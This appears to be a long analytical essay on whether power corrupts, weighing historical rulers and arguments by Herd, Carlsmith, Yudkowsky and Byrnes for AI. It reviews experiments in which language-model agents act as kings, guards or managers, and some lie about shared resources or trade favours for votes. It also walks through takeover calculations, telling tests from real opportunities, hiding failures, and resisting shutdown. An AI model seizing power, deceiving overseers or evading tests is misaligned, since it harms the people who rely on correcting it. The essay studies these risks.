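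The point about money applies even to quite selfish people. Suppose a noble values each unit a serf gains at 0.05 of a unit of his own. Giving up 10 units of dues is worth (0.05 × 10) − 10 = −9.5 to him, so he collects them. A ruler with more wealth than he can use might lose only 0.01 units of enjoyment by providing the same 10. Even if he cares no more about other people than the noble did, providing them is worth 0.5 − 0.01 = +0.49 to him, so he does. But this works only if he runs out of other uses for his wealth, which wouldn't happen if he wanted to fill as many galaxies as possible with monuments to himself.

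Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99%. For the people most likely to gain control, Herd estimates a 1 to 10% chance that the ruler would be a truly horrible person and the outcome terrible. Herd says these are guesses, and they depend heavily on which kinds of people tend to gain power. Herd thinks that fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards most others, but that they are overrepresented among the powerful. If such people make up 1% of the population and are ten times as likely as anyone else to win control, the chance that the winner is one of them is 10 ÷ (10 + 99), or about 9%. If they are fifty times as likely, it is about 34%.

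### cousin_it's case against it

cousin_it argues that subjects have usually fared worse when power was more absolute and less accountable. King Leopold II was good to Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time, so his character alone cannot explain the difference. Herd replies that Leopold wanted rubber, and that a ruler with a superintelligence would not need to exploit anyone for it.

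But people may be no safer when a ruler doesn't need them. cousin_it notes that the early United States didn't need Native Americans' labour and took their land. An extremely rich ruler could easily spare resources for his favourite creatures, but he might design new ones that he liked better than people. Even a well-meaning ruler might force his religion or ideology on everyone. If there were several such rulers, competition would favour those who spent least on ordinary people.

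cousin_it would therefore rather spread AI widely, and points out that India had repeated famines under British rule that ended with independence. Herd thinks this is more dangerous, because people could use powerful AI to invent new weapons, and the world would need a defence against every one of them.

They also disagree about whether a ruler's AI would give him honest advice. Herd blames most deaths under dictators on incompetence and false information, which an honest superintelligence would correct. cousin_it expects rulers to choose an AI that agrees with them, just as they have always chosen flatterers. Herd answers that the ruler would have to order the AI to flatter him, and would remember doing so. Mao's record suggests that knowing this might not stop a ruler. He purged a critic despite knowing that fear made officials lie, and telling a machine to be more agreeable would be much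 easier than a purge.

### Comfort, admiration and advice

Some readers doubted that even a safe, well-informed ruler would become a better person. One argued that moral progress often comes from hard work and unpleasant emotions, which a comfortable ruler could avoid. This reader imagined a three-year-old whose AI grants every wish, and doubted that the child would grow into a good adult.

The same reader questioned Herd's reliance on long periods of time. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that the ruler asks for help in becoming a better person, and a 3% chance that he instead changes himself in a way that makes him lose interest in becoming better. The chance that he ever asks is then about 1 in 4, even if he lives for a million years.

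Another reader pointed out that people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them, so a dictator might control culture to protect his reputation. Herd agrees this is a concern, but thinks the easiest way to win admiration would be to give people what they want. Herd also mentions that the dictator could have the AI make everyone admire him, and suggests that this need not be very harmful in itself. Many people would consider it a serious harm, and the victims could not object.

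An AI adviser could also change the ruler's values. An AI that preferred Confucianism or Scientology might persuade him that adopting that belief system would make him happier. Herd's prediction that most rulers would become roughly libertarian utilitarians may depend on an AI that already leans that way. Even an honest AI has to decide which questions to raise first, and that choice can affect his conclusions.

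A critical comment under Herd's essay compares its argument to the claim that "the real dictatorship has never been tried". The commenter argues that someone who does great harm for a small profit is evil in the ordinary sense, even if he would not harm people for nothing. Herd replies that profit would no longer matter, and that a good outcome on average requires only that rulers feel more empathy than sadism. They disagree partly about what counts as a good person. The commenter wants a ruler who would resist temptation, while Herd assumes the ruler would not face any.

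### Carlsmith's argument

Herd assumes that most people would be happy with a future built on an ordinary person's values. In "An even deeper atheism" (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explores an argument that they might not be. The argument starts from Yudkowsky's claim that human values are fragile. For example, a superintelligence that had nearly all of them but never got bored might fill the universe with one ideal experience repeated forever.

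The usual argument for this claim is a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once someone tries to maximize the measure. In extremal Goodhart, this happens because extreme cases differ from the ordinary ones in which the measure and the goal went together. MIRI's *New paper* (2018) uses height and basketball skill as an example. Taller people tend to be better players, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 2.72 metres tall because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.

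Two people's values can diverge in the same way. Suppose a ruler judges a society by adding up its comfort, weighted at 0.51, and its freedom, weighted at 0.49. One of his subjects thinks a society is only as good as whichever of the two it has less of.

| Society | Comfort | Freedom | Ruler's score | Subject's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor and balanced | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rich and balanced | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
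| The ruler's ideal | 100 | 0 | 51 | 0 |

As long as custom and opposition keep comfort and freedom equal, the ruler and his subject agree about every society they see. If the ruler can divide the 100 units as he likes, he puts them all into comfort, which gains him one point and leaves his subject with nothing.

Carlsmith observes that this argument applies to people as well as machines. If slightly wrong values are disastrous in a superintelligence, slightly different values should be disastrous in a person who commands one. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a universe of people living inside machines that simulate perfect lives, which Yudkowsky would consider a terrible loss. Two utilitarians may agree about most policies today, but with unlimited power one would fill the universe with bliss, while the other, who cares only about preventing suffering, might prefer it empty.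 By this argument, most people with such power would be as dangerous to one another as a misaligned AI. They could not even trust their future selves, since reading a book or falling in love also changes people a little.

Carlsmith does not endorse this conclusion and thinks many people would do far better with such power than a misaligned AI would. He suggests much of the danger comes from imagining anyone as an all-powerful dictator. People with different values live together now partly because nobody has to find out what the others would do with absolute power.

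### Ways out of the argument

One reply is that small differences are not always disastrous. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat a measure as the true goal plus an error, and prove that the outcome depends on the error. If both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, raising the measure also raises the goal without limit. For example, if the goal has a variance of 3, the error has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, about three-quarters of a very high score comes from the goal. But if errors can be enormous and the largest ones occur where the goal is low, the expected value of the goal falls towards zero as the measure rises. In one such case, doubling the required score cuts that value to about a quarter. Nobody knows which case better describes the differences between human values.

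What counts as a disaster also matters. *No easy eutopia* argues that a single flaw in our values could cost us most of what the future might be worth. But it measures the loss against the best future people could achieve, so a future that falls far short could still be wonderful by today's standards. It acknowledges the strange consequence that people should prefer a 60–40 gamble between the best future and extinction to a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. Someone who would refuse that gamble has less reason to fear a kind ruler with slightly different values.

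A ruler can also care about other people getting what they want. If the ruler in the example gives 5% of the weight to his subject's score, his old ideal is worth 0.95 × 51 ≈ 48.5 to him and the balanced society is worth 50, so he keeps the balance. He needs more concern for others if he disagrees with them more. If he weighted comfort at 0.8 and freedom at 0.2, he would have to give his subject's score more than 37.5% of the weight to keep the balance.

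The other main response is to argue that people would come to share the same values if they thought for long enough with good advice. Carlsmith considers this a convenient assumption that nobody has properly defended. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt it. People now agree about the value of health and wealth largely because these help with almost any aim, so the agreement may end once everyone has plenty of both. Pressure to conform also produces agreement. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 when the US government demanded it, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

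Most people have also done little moral reflection. Forethought compares them to people who set out from the same spot in different directions. After 10 metres they are still close together, but after 100 miles they may be far apart. A superintelligent adviser could correct their factual mistakes and faulty logic, but their different starting values could still lead them to very different moral views.

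Past moral progress offers limited reassurance, since much of it came from mistreated groups protesting, going on strike and building movements, all of which an absolute ruler could ignore. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay distrusted even their own judgement for a related reason, saying they did not know how to reflect well except among people of roughly equal power.

### What the human evidence can support

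Herd and cousin_it both have to extrapolate far beyond any known historical case, which creates an extremal Goodhart problem of its own. More power has often gone with worse treatment of subjects, but the evidence comes only from rulers who had rivals, poor information and limited resources. Without those conditions, the pattern could weaken, reverse or grow stronger.

The evidence supports Herd's claim that circumstances strongly affect conduct. It also suggests that fear makes some rulers crueller, but the Spanish settlers had little to fear from the Taíno. Herd's case therefore depends more on abundance than on safety. Abundance may stop people from enslaving others for their labour, because machines would do the work, but it may not stop people who despise those they enslave.

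The idea that security improves character has much less support. Swedish lottery winners' moral attitudes hardly changed, and surveys suggest that adults' values are fairly stable. Las Casas became a better man while he had power over others, but a Bible verse and friars' criticism are more likely reasons than comfort. In laboratory studies, power made some people more generous and others more selfish, which suggests that much depends on who the ruler is.

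Most people seem to care about others at least a little, as Herd's first premise requires. But a ruler's goodwill toward people in general doesn't protect a group he excludes from it. The men of Battalion 101 could be loyal to their comrades while they murdered Jews, and Washington tried to recover Ona Judge in the same year he gave up the presidency.

No evidence covers anything like the centuries of reflection that Herd imagines. The longest survey described earlier followed British politicians for about 40 years. Suppose someone's values shift by a tenth of a standard deviation each decade, which would be hard to notice. If the shifts are random, they will typically add up to about one standard deviation after 1,000 years (0.1 × √100). If they all go in the same direction, they will add up to ten standard deviations, and a ruler who seemed stable for a lifetime would become unrecognizable.

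## Whether a trained AI gaining capability resembles a person gaining power

Herd's imagined ruler has human instincts, as did everyone in the historical cases. An AI system has no ancestors who competed for food or mates. If people abuse power because of how they evolved, an AI might not have that tendency, but it might also lack whatever keeps decent people from abusing power.

### An evolutionary account of corruption

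Yudkowsky's "Why Does Power Corrupt?" (2008) gives an evolutionary explanation, long before he wrote about capabilities outrunning alignment. Among our ancestors, a man who used power to take several wives and give his own children more meat would have left more descendants. But announcing this plan would not have made him chief, and people are not good enough liars to hide it reliably. Yudkowsky suggests that natural selection therefore favoured people who honestly believe that the present rulers are corrupt and that the tribe would be better off without them.

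Once such a person wins, he enjoys having power. He thinks he deserves some reward, so taking many wives seems right to him. Helping his children also seems right, because they seem more deserving than other people's. He never planned any of this. He behaves this way because many of his ancestors did so and left descendants.

Yudkowsky describes once feeling a mild form of the temptation of power. After a reporter wrote an unfair article about him, he drafted a response and realized that he could leave out the reporter's side and nobody would challenge him. The thought alone gave him a rush of pleasure. He recognized what it was, and it faded within a few minutes, so he thinks people can resist the temptation.

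He accepts that some readers will call this a just-so story, and that hunter-gatherer bands tend to stop any one man from rising far above the others. If few of our ancestors ever had much power, natural selection had little chance to shape their response to it. One reader suggested a simpler explanation, that intelligent animals like to test limits and provoke reactions, so a petty official might enjoy pushing people around without any special instinct for power.

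Some of the historical cases fit the account better than others. Museveni's son commands his army, as the account might predict, but Robespierre lived modestly. Lenin had defended the use of force in print before he took power, so he was not a gentle idealist changed by office. If Yudkowsky is right about the others, power revealed a disposition they already had but did not know about.

### What it implies for machines

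The next day, in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky argued that power was unlikely to corrupt a Friendly AI, comparing this to the AI "starting to bleed red blood". He thought that corruption depends on specific circuits that genes build in human brains, and that these would not appear in a machine by accident.

People, by contrast, run on what he calls "corrupted hardware", so they should distrust the feeling that they ought to take over. Suppose that seizing power would really help the tribe on 1 occasion in 100, and a man always recognizes that occasion. If his bias also makes seizing power seem right on 20% of the other 99, then whenever it seems right, the chance that it is right is only

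1 ÷ (1 + 0.2 × 99) ≈ 5%.

A person does better to follow a rule against seizing power, even for the good of the tribe. A machine that wrongly judged that seizing power would help only 0.1% of the time would be right in about 91% of the cases where it made that judgment, so it would have less need of the rule.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Yudkowsky defined a Friendly AI as one whose makers had already succeeded in giving it good aims. An AI could also seize power without enjoying it or being corrupt in the human sense, because almost any aim is easier to achieve with more control over the world.

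The evolutionary account also suggests a way training could go wrong. Yudkowsky's young revolutionary is sincere, so he could pass a lie detector test and still abuse power later. If training can leave an AI with a similar disposition that it cannot detect and that appears only when conditions change, then its honest description of its own intentions is not enough to show how it will act after such a change.

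However, natural selection could favour the abuse of power only because some of our ancestors had power to abuse. Training would do the same only if it rewarded an AI for exploiting power, perhaps in games or simulated businesses. Otherwise, whatever the AI did with real power would be a by-product of what it had learned for other reasons, like the key-collecting agent's behaviour in a room full of keys.

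Language models weaken the reassuring conclusion further. They first learn by predicting human writing, much of it by or about people defending their privileges. A model could pick up human responses to power from this writing without having the circuits that cause them in people. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay guessed that a model would make more self-serving arguments when it wrote as someone of high status. But people also write admiringly about Washington and Mandela, so a model could learn restraint from the same writing.

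### Byrnes's absent designer

Byrnes thinks natural selection is a poor analogy for AI training, because programmers deliberately write an AI's learning procedure and choose what it rewards. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* he instead imagines a demigod called Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to be good at passing on their genes. She gives them brains that learn throughout life, and innate drives to guide that learning, such as an aversion to pain and a taste for sweet food. She tests her design on groups of people in Africa, makes some adjustments, leaves, and comes back in 2025.

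Ev stands for the programmers, and what a person learns in a lifetime stands for AI training. Ev's long absence stands for a period in which AI systems work things out for themselves, without people understanding or approving each step.

Modern life surprises her. People take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. They have invented ice cream and video games, which satisfy the drives she gave them more directly than anything in her tests did. As in the original analogy, they also have fewer children than they could, and men don't spend their life savings competing to become sperm donors.

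The innate drives stay the same throughout the story, and people create the new circumstances themselves. A new king, by contrast, usually takes over a position that others have held, so his subjects have some idea of what to expect. An AI that kept inventing new technologies would keep giving itself options that nobody had had before. If we judged from human cases of power, we would therefore probably underestimate how unfamiliar an AI's circumstances could become.

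But Byrnes's analogy is better evidence that a capable AI would be unpredictable than that it would be dangerous, because a designer can be surprised without being harmed. Some writers argue that Ev should be fairly pleased, since humans have not died out and most still want children. Byrnes replies that it depends on what she wanted. If doctors one day replaced DNA with a sturdier molecule, she might be delighted or horrified, and she may never have considered the question. He also grants that programmers can supervise their creations much more closely than Ev did.

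### Whether kindness depends on instinct

Byrnes argues for the danger in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), an imaginary conversation with an optimist. The optimist points out that almost none of the minds we know, human or artificial, are ruthless. Byrnes answers that an AI able to run a company for years must have some way of finding actions that work, and he thinks only two ways are practical.

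One way for an AI to choose actions is to search for whatever will bring about certain outcomes, which philosophers call consequentialism. Byrnes argues that such a system is ruthless by default. It may drug a person if its makers reward it when that person is happy, and if they penalize lies, it learns to avoid getting caught lying. People also pursue outcomes, but evolution gave them social instincts that make them care about others, and nobody yet knows how to build an equivalent into an AI.

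The other way is to imitate people. Byrnes thinks language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, and that they are fairly mild because the people they imitate are. But he doubts that imitation can take them far beyond human knowledge. In mathematics, a proof checker can test a system's new ideas, but most fields have no such test.

Byrnes illustrates what he thinks is missing by imagining millions of models sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years. To make progress, they would have to keep learning from their own ideas and find some way to decide which were worth keeping. He thinks they would have to judge ideas by results, and that this would gradually remove the mildness they had learned from people.

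If each round of new learning adds half as much material as the original human writing, the human writing will be about 2% of the total after 100 rounds. One commenter proposed continuing to train the models' character throughout. If this made up 10% of every round, human writing and character training together would still be about 12% of the total after 100 rounds, and would never fall below 10%. The commenter thought this would more likely than not keep the models nice. But nobody knows how much influence a given share of the material would have, and a small amount of training can sometimes matter a great deal.

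Byrnes's two categories also overlap. People pursue distant goals persistently, and most of them never come close to murder. A model that imitated people closely enough might learn to combine ambition with restraint in the same way. But social instincts are not enough to ensure good conduct. The Spanish settlers and the men of Battalion 101 presumably had normal social instincts, yet they killed people they did not see as part of their own group.

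### People as evidence about how values form

Alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued in 2022 that their field had neglected its best evidence, which is human beings. People are intelligent and many of them really care about others, so some process must produce that combination. Researchers can study that process instead of guessing how an imaginary mind would behave.

Turner and Pope want an explanation of how values develop within one lifetime. That evolution favoured kindness does not explain this. A person's genes cannot specify who his family will be, yet he usually comes to love them. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them intense pleasure if it killed someone they loved. Somehow simple rewards in childhood lead people to value other people and not just the rewards.

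A sceptic replied that people treat each other well partly because they have similar amounts of power, and that they treat animals much worse. A healthy person may support care for the sick because he could fall ill himself, but an agent that could never become weak would lack this reason. Defenders of the argument answered that loving parents and vegans care about beings far weaker than themselves. They also compared kindness to flight. No bird can lift a ton, but engineers used the principles of bird flight to build aircraft that can.

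By this standard, a list of cruel rulers is weak evidence about AI, because it shows what the rulers did but not how they came to have their values. The case of Las Casas may be more useful than Lenin's, since Las Casas's values improved while he held power over others. The case of the Cherokee children whose characters improved after their families received casino money may be more useful still. But even if researchers fully understood such cases, the same process might not work in a machine that learns differently.

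### How human-like safe motives must be

The differences between people and machines need not be alarming if an AI can be safe without a human-like mind. In a 2025 essay, written shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, Carlsmith argues that it can, even with quite alien motives. In his view, it needs to follow instructions and reject certain actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power, but it does not need to want exactly the future that people want.

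Carlsmith illustrates this with an AI that values "schmonesty" instead of honesty. The two concepts agree in every training case but differ in some others. The difference is dangerous only if it arises in a situation the AI encounters and where dishonesty could do great harm. Similarly, an image classifier can be reliable in ordinary use even though a carefully altered picture of a cat would fool it. Language models also learn human concepts such as honesty early in training, whereas our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that evolution could have made them care about.

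Rules that forbid particular actions may fail because a capable system may find a harmful action they do not cover. An AI that refuses to lie might still take power without lying. Similarly, presidents who overstay their term limits usually get the constitution changed or reinterpreted instead of openly breaking it. The Moriori elders show that people can keep a rule even when doing so brings them terrible harm, but their rule was a plain ban on killing, which left little room for reinterpretation.

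Carlsmith accepts that this is a problem and that rules may carry too little weight when the stakes are high. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares but still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives in a system smarter than people.

### Drives, capability and fear

Evolution was very unlikely to produce a creature that served an unrelated species at its own expense. AI developers can at least try to build such a system, and they don't need to give it a craving for status, so human evidence is too pessimistic on these points. It is too optimistic about kindness, because even bad rulers usually begin with some capacity for sympathy and shame, which an AI would have only if training supplied it. A language model that has absorbed both human ambition and human sympathy resembles a human ruler more than Byrnes's goal-seeking system does.

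Evidence from people who gain power is too hopeful when applied to AI, because gaining capability differs from gaining power. A man who inherits a throne becomes no cleverer, and he needs other people to obey him. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues that an agent better than people at planning, persuasion and coordination could take control of resources and institutions without anyone granting it power.

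In another 2025 essay, Carlsmith gives a framework that shows why ability alone could change behavior. His example is an employee who could steal $10 million from her company but would then have to live on the run. Her choice depends on how much she wants the money, dislikes lying and stealing, and fears failure, on how content she is with her job, and on her chance of success.

Suppose an AI values the power it could seize at 100, minds the necessary wrongdoing at 60, minds failure at 80, and values continuing its normal work at 20. With a 50% chance of success, seizing power is worth

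0.5 × (100 − 60) − 0.5 × 80 = −20,

so it keeps working. If greater skill raises the chance to 95%, seizing power is worth

0.95 × (100 − 60) − 0.05 × 80 = 34,

and it acts, with exactly the same values. If it minded the wrongdoing at 80, the total would be only 15, and it would go on working. A restraint that is strong enough for a weak system may therefore be too weak for a strong one. In one way, though, greater capability should help. Mao believed false harvest reports for months, and a more capable mind would be harder to fool.

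The human evidence could overstate or understate the danger from AI, because fear affects how people use power and an AI may not feel it. Lenin and Museveni had enemies who might have killed them. An AI may not dread death or prison, and has no family to protect, so it may lack a common motive for cruelty. But fear of punishment also restrains people, and an AI that does not mind punishment is harder to deter. An AI could also resist shutdown without fear, because it cannot finish a task once it is switched off. Competition between AI companies, or between the systems themselves, could then put it in much the same position as a ruler with rivals.

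### Copying, correction and testing

A dictator depends on officers who have consciences of their own. If each of ten officers independently has a 20% chance of refusing a terrible order, the chance that at least one refuses is about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Ten identical copies of an AI in the same situation would probably all make the same choice, so the chance of any refusal would stay near 20%. Judging AI by human cases would therefore make us too optimistic about refusals. Real copies would have different instructions and see different things, though, so they might not all agree. Carlsmith expects that if a few instances misbehaved, developers could use the others to help deal with them, but this works only if the others do not share the flaw.

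The human evidence makes the outlook for AI seem worse than it is, because developers can retrain an AI that behaves badly or go back to an earlier version. Ugandans had no such way to restore in 1989 the views Museveni had expressed in 1986. But developers can only do this if they notice the problem and still control the AI. Retraining on visible failures could also teach a system to hide them, much as Byrnes's imaginary AI learns not to get caught lying.

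Developers can also record everything an AI does and study its internal workings, whereas rulers do much of their business in private. This too should make an AI safer than a king. But people also watch one another. *Alignment is social* (2025) describes the basic alignment problem of human societies as getting self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others. Most of us learn early that neighbours and colleagues will judge us, and we usually want to fit in. Voudouris and colleagues note that AI systems work at a speed and scale that make them hard to supervise. If supervisors can check only a small part of the work, an AI may face less scrutiny than a mayor whose town has a local newspaper.

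The greatest advantage with AI may be that developers can test it by repeatedly offering it fake opportunities to seize power. Nobody could put Lenin through a thousand realistic revolutions before the real one. If an AI refuses 3,000 times in a row, developers can be 95% confident that it would accept less than about 0.1% of similar offers (3 ÷ 3,000). Even at a rate of 0.1%, it would accept about ten of 10,000 real opportunities.

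The calculation assumes that real opportunities resemble the tests and that the AI cannot tell them apart. Yudkowsky and Soares's mock dictator could tell his test from real power, because he knew the townspeople could still beat him up. Byrnes adds that a system that keeps learning may later develop ideas that no earlier test covered, and he compares the problem to predicting how a person's goals will change over decades. The human evidence therefore overstates the risk from systems that stay much as they were when developers tested them, but overstates it by less for systems that keep changing.

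### The five explanations in an AI system

All five explanations of bad conduct by powerful people could apply to an AI, but different events would trigger them.

| Explanation | How it could work in an AI | What could trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Revelation | Aims that were wrong from the start, or restraints that were too weak, begin to show | New abilities, new options or less oversight |
| Value change | Further learning alters its aims | Years of learning from results, or rewards for unscrupulous success |
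| Selection | Developers keep and copy the systems that score best, including ruthless ones | Competition that rewards only results |
| Pressure of the position | A goal and a threat to it push most systems towards the same conduct | Orders to beat a rival, or a planned shutdown |
| Bad information | It does harm because it believes false reports | Reliance on people or other AI systems that have reason to mislead it |

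Revelation requires the least of an AI, because the disposition exists before the circumstances change. This was true of Yudkowsky's revolutionary and the key-collecting agent, and the AI in the calculation above needed only a better chance of success to act differently. Value change requires the AI to keep learning after developers have checked it. In people, the best evidence of value change came from those who did wrong and then adjusted their principles to match. Something similar could happen to an AI if its developers trained it on records of its own successes without noticing that it had cheated in some of them.

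Developers can tell these two explanations apart in a way historians can't, by saving a copy of the AI before it gains new powers and later putting that copy in the new situation. If the old copy also behaves badly, the disposition was already there. If it behaves well, the newer version's values may have changed, but the old copy may also not be capable enough to see the opportunity.

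## Language models placed in positions of power

Researchers can run one language model many times from the same starting point, giving it more power in some runs than in others. Since nobody retrains the model between runs, any difference in its conduct comes from the situation. These experiments can therefore test whether power reveals values the model already had and whether the position itself pressures it to act differently, but not whether power has a lasting effect on its values.

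Models are also trained on many texts about kings, prison guards and corrupt ministers, so a model given one of these roles may only be imitating such a character. That could still be dangerous if someone put it in charge of a real prison, but it would not show how the model behaves when it gains power in a role described more plainly. Researchers have to separate role-playing from the effect of power by changing the model's powers while keeping the description of its role the same, or by changing the description while keeping the powers the same.

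### Guards and prisoners

In *I Want to Break Free!*, Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024) had pairs of AI agents play a guard and a prisoner who wanted to escape or to get an extra hour in the yard. They analysed about 1,000 conversations by Llama 3, Command R and Orca 2. Compared with giving the guard no personality, instructing it to be abusive raised the share of toxic messages by 25 percentage points, and instructing it to be respectful lowered the share by 12. Some guards without a stated personality were abusive too. Telling the agents that the study was based on Zimbardo's prison experiment made little difference.

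But every agent was told it was a guard or a prisoner, and the experiment included no conversations between equals. It therefore cannot show whether the guards were abusive because they had power or because the models associate guards with abuse.

### Dividing money

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept. In the ultimatum game, the other player can refuse, and then neither gets anything. According to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), people typically offer 40 to 50% when the recipient can refuse but only 20 to 30% when the recipient can't, which suggests that much of their fairness depends on the recipient's power to refuse.

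In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) had eight models play the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split money with another. They ran up to 100 trials for each variation in the instructions. Most models usually split the money equally. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away more than half, and only Qwen tended to keep more for itself. Gemini's generosity depended partly on wording, since it gave far more when the currency was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin". Models also have no use for the money, so giving it away is easy. The researchers did not run a comparison in which the recipient could refuse the split, so they could not measure how having power over the recipient affected the models' choices.

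*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) did vary this power. In games where GPT-4.1 represented rival groups, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, each at some group's expense. When each group had a veto, only two offers passed, and both benefited everyone. These figures cover only the offers that passed, so the veto may have protected the weaker group without making the proposer fairer.

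Ali's games with another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, suggest that proposers can also fail through poor reasoning. Every group had a veto, and two of the four possible plans benefited everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have succeeded about half the time. The model succeeded in only 6 of 60 games, but in 31 when Ali showed it how many groups gained from each plan. Greed alone does not explain the first result, because even a selfish proposer needed a plan the others would accept.

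### Bosses and kings

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapts an experiment in which people share a resource and one of them has more power. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to $120, but the pool is permanently lost if it falls below $12. Each copy earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves.

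In the basic game, each of the four agents can take up to $30 a round. In the second, one agent is a boss who has the same limit but moves last and sees what the others took. In the third, a king also moves last but can take everything that remains. In the fourth, the king also tells the others the size of the pool and can lie about it. The table shows the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds, for six of Borah's eleven models, with five runs each.

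| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Kings who could lie about the pool did so in 108 of 115 rounds.

Most of the kings were also bad at being selfish. Suppose the three peasants take $20 each and leave $60. A king who takes it all earns 60 ÷ 3 = 20, which ends the game. A king who takes nothing earns 60 ÷ 4 = 15, and the pool grows back to $120. If he waits until the last round to take everything, he earns 11 × 15 + 20 = 185. GPT-4o mini answered every test question about sustainable amounts correctly, yet as king it took nearly everything in the first round. This is a poor example of Lord Acton's saying that power tends to corrupt, because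 the king's competence failed too.

GPT-4o and o3 came closer to competent selfishness. In the long runs that Borah shows, their kings took little until the final round, then took a large share. Like a Brazilian mayor's honest first term, eleven rounds of restraint can reflect either decency or waiting for a better time to take more.

Borah also replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral letters to test whether the models were playing a role. GPT-4o mini still emptied the pool in all five runs, and GPT-4o still preserved it in all five. The labels therefore do not explain the models' behavior, although Borah tested only these two models and they may have recognized the type of game anyway.

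GPT-5's written reasoning changed most clearly with its powers. Human readers judged that GPT-5 considered the group's welfare in 80% of samples as a boss, 25% as a king and none as a king who could lie, though there were only about ten samples for each role. GPT-5's peasants took more than a sustainable share 8% of the time under a boss and 64% under a king, perhaps because they expected the king to leave nothing. The king may have taken too much partly because the peasants did.

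*PAVE* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which groups of GPT-4 agents sharing a resource earned more and lasted longer when they elected a leader than leaderless groups did.

### Managers and ministers

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents decide how much to contribute to a common fund. A manager could punish or reward the others, and in some versions the agents elected a manager every five rounds. When the manager's job was unpaid, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen Plus privately offered favours for votes. When it came with a small salary, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok did too, but GPT-4o never did. Groups in which every agent was the same model never replaced their manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 4 of 48.

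The salary changed the agents' conduct while the role's name stayed the same, so this comparison can distinguish role-playing from a response to incentives. But the instructions told every agent to maximize its own earnings, so trading favours for a paid job was closer to obedience than to corruption. Seyedin and colleagues also ran each version only five times and reported no margins of error.

In these experiments, a model's conduct without power was a poor guide to how well it used power, so tests of weak systems may not show how they would act with power. Without a manager, Grok contributed in only 16% of cases, but groups that it managed did nearly as well as Claude's. GPT-4o almost always contributed as an ordinary member but was not among the best elected managers.

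Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, put models in charge of institutions such as a treasury and a parliament. They compared three ways of distributing authority, which they called communist, socialist and federal, and had a separate model look for corruption in the transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents directly abused their office in 10% of runs under the communist system, 0% under the socialist and 60% under the federal. For GPT-5 mini agents, the figures were 75%, 30% and 42%. GPT-5 mini behaved much the same when they removed the political labels, but they did not check this for the other models.

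In the paper's experiment, a larger Qwen model did slightly better than a small one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is far more capable than either, did much better. These results count against the paper's suggestion that sufficiently capable models become corrupt under any structure, which is based on the small Qwen model doing so in every run. The experiment also had no version in which the agents lacked authority, so it cannot show whether authority itself made them worse.

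### Teams of agents

A model can also face an unfamiliar social setting without gaining any power. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

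Nobody could meet both goals. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even a program that treated 27 of them and nobody else would cost

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient.

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and teams tended to sacrifice more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for the other two models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap (3 points) and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Greater capability did not consistently widen or narrow the gap.

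Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program and notice that it missed patients. When they noticed, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. Differences in testing, noticing and trying to fix problems accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task but much less of it in the news task. Developers usually want an agent to stick to its assignment, so the coders were not necessarily callous.

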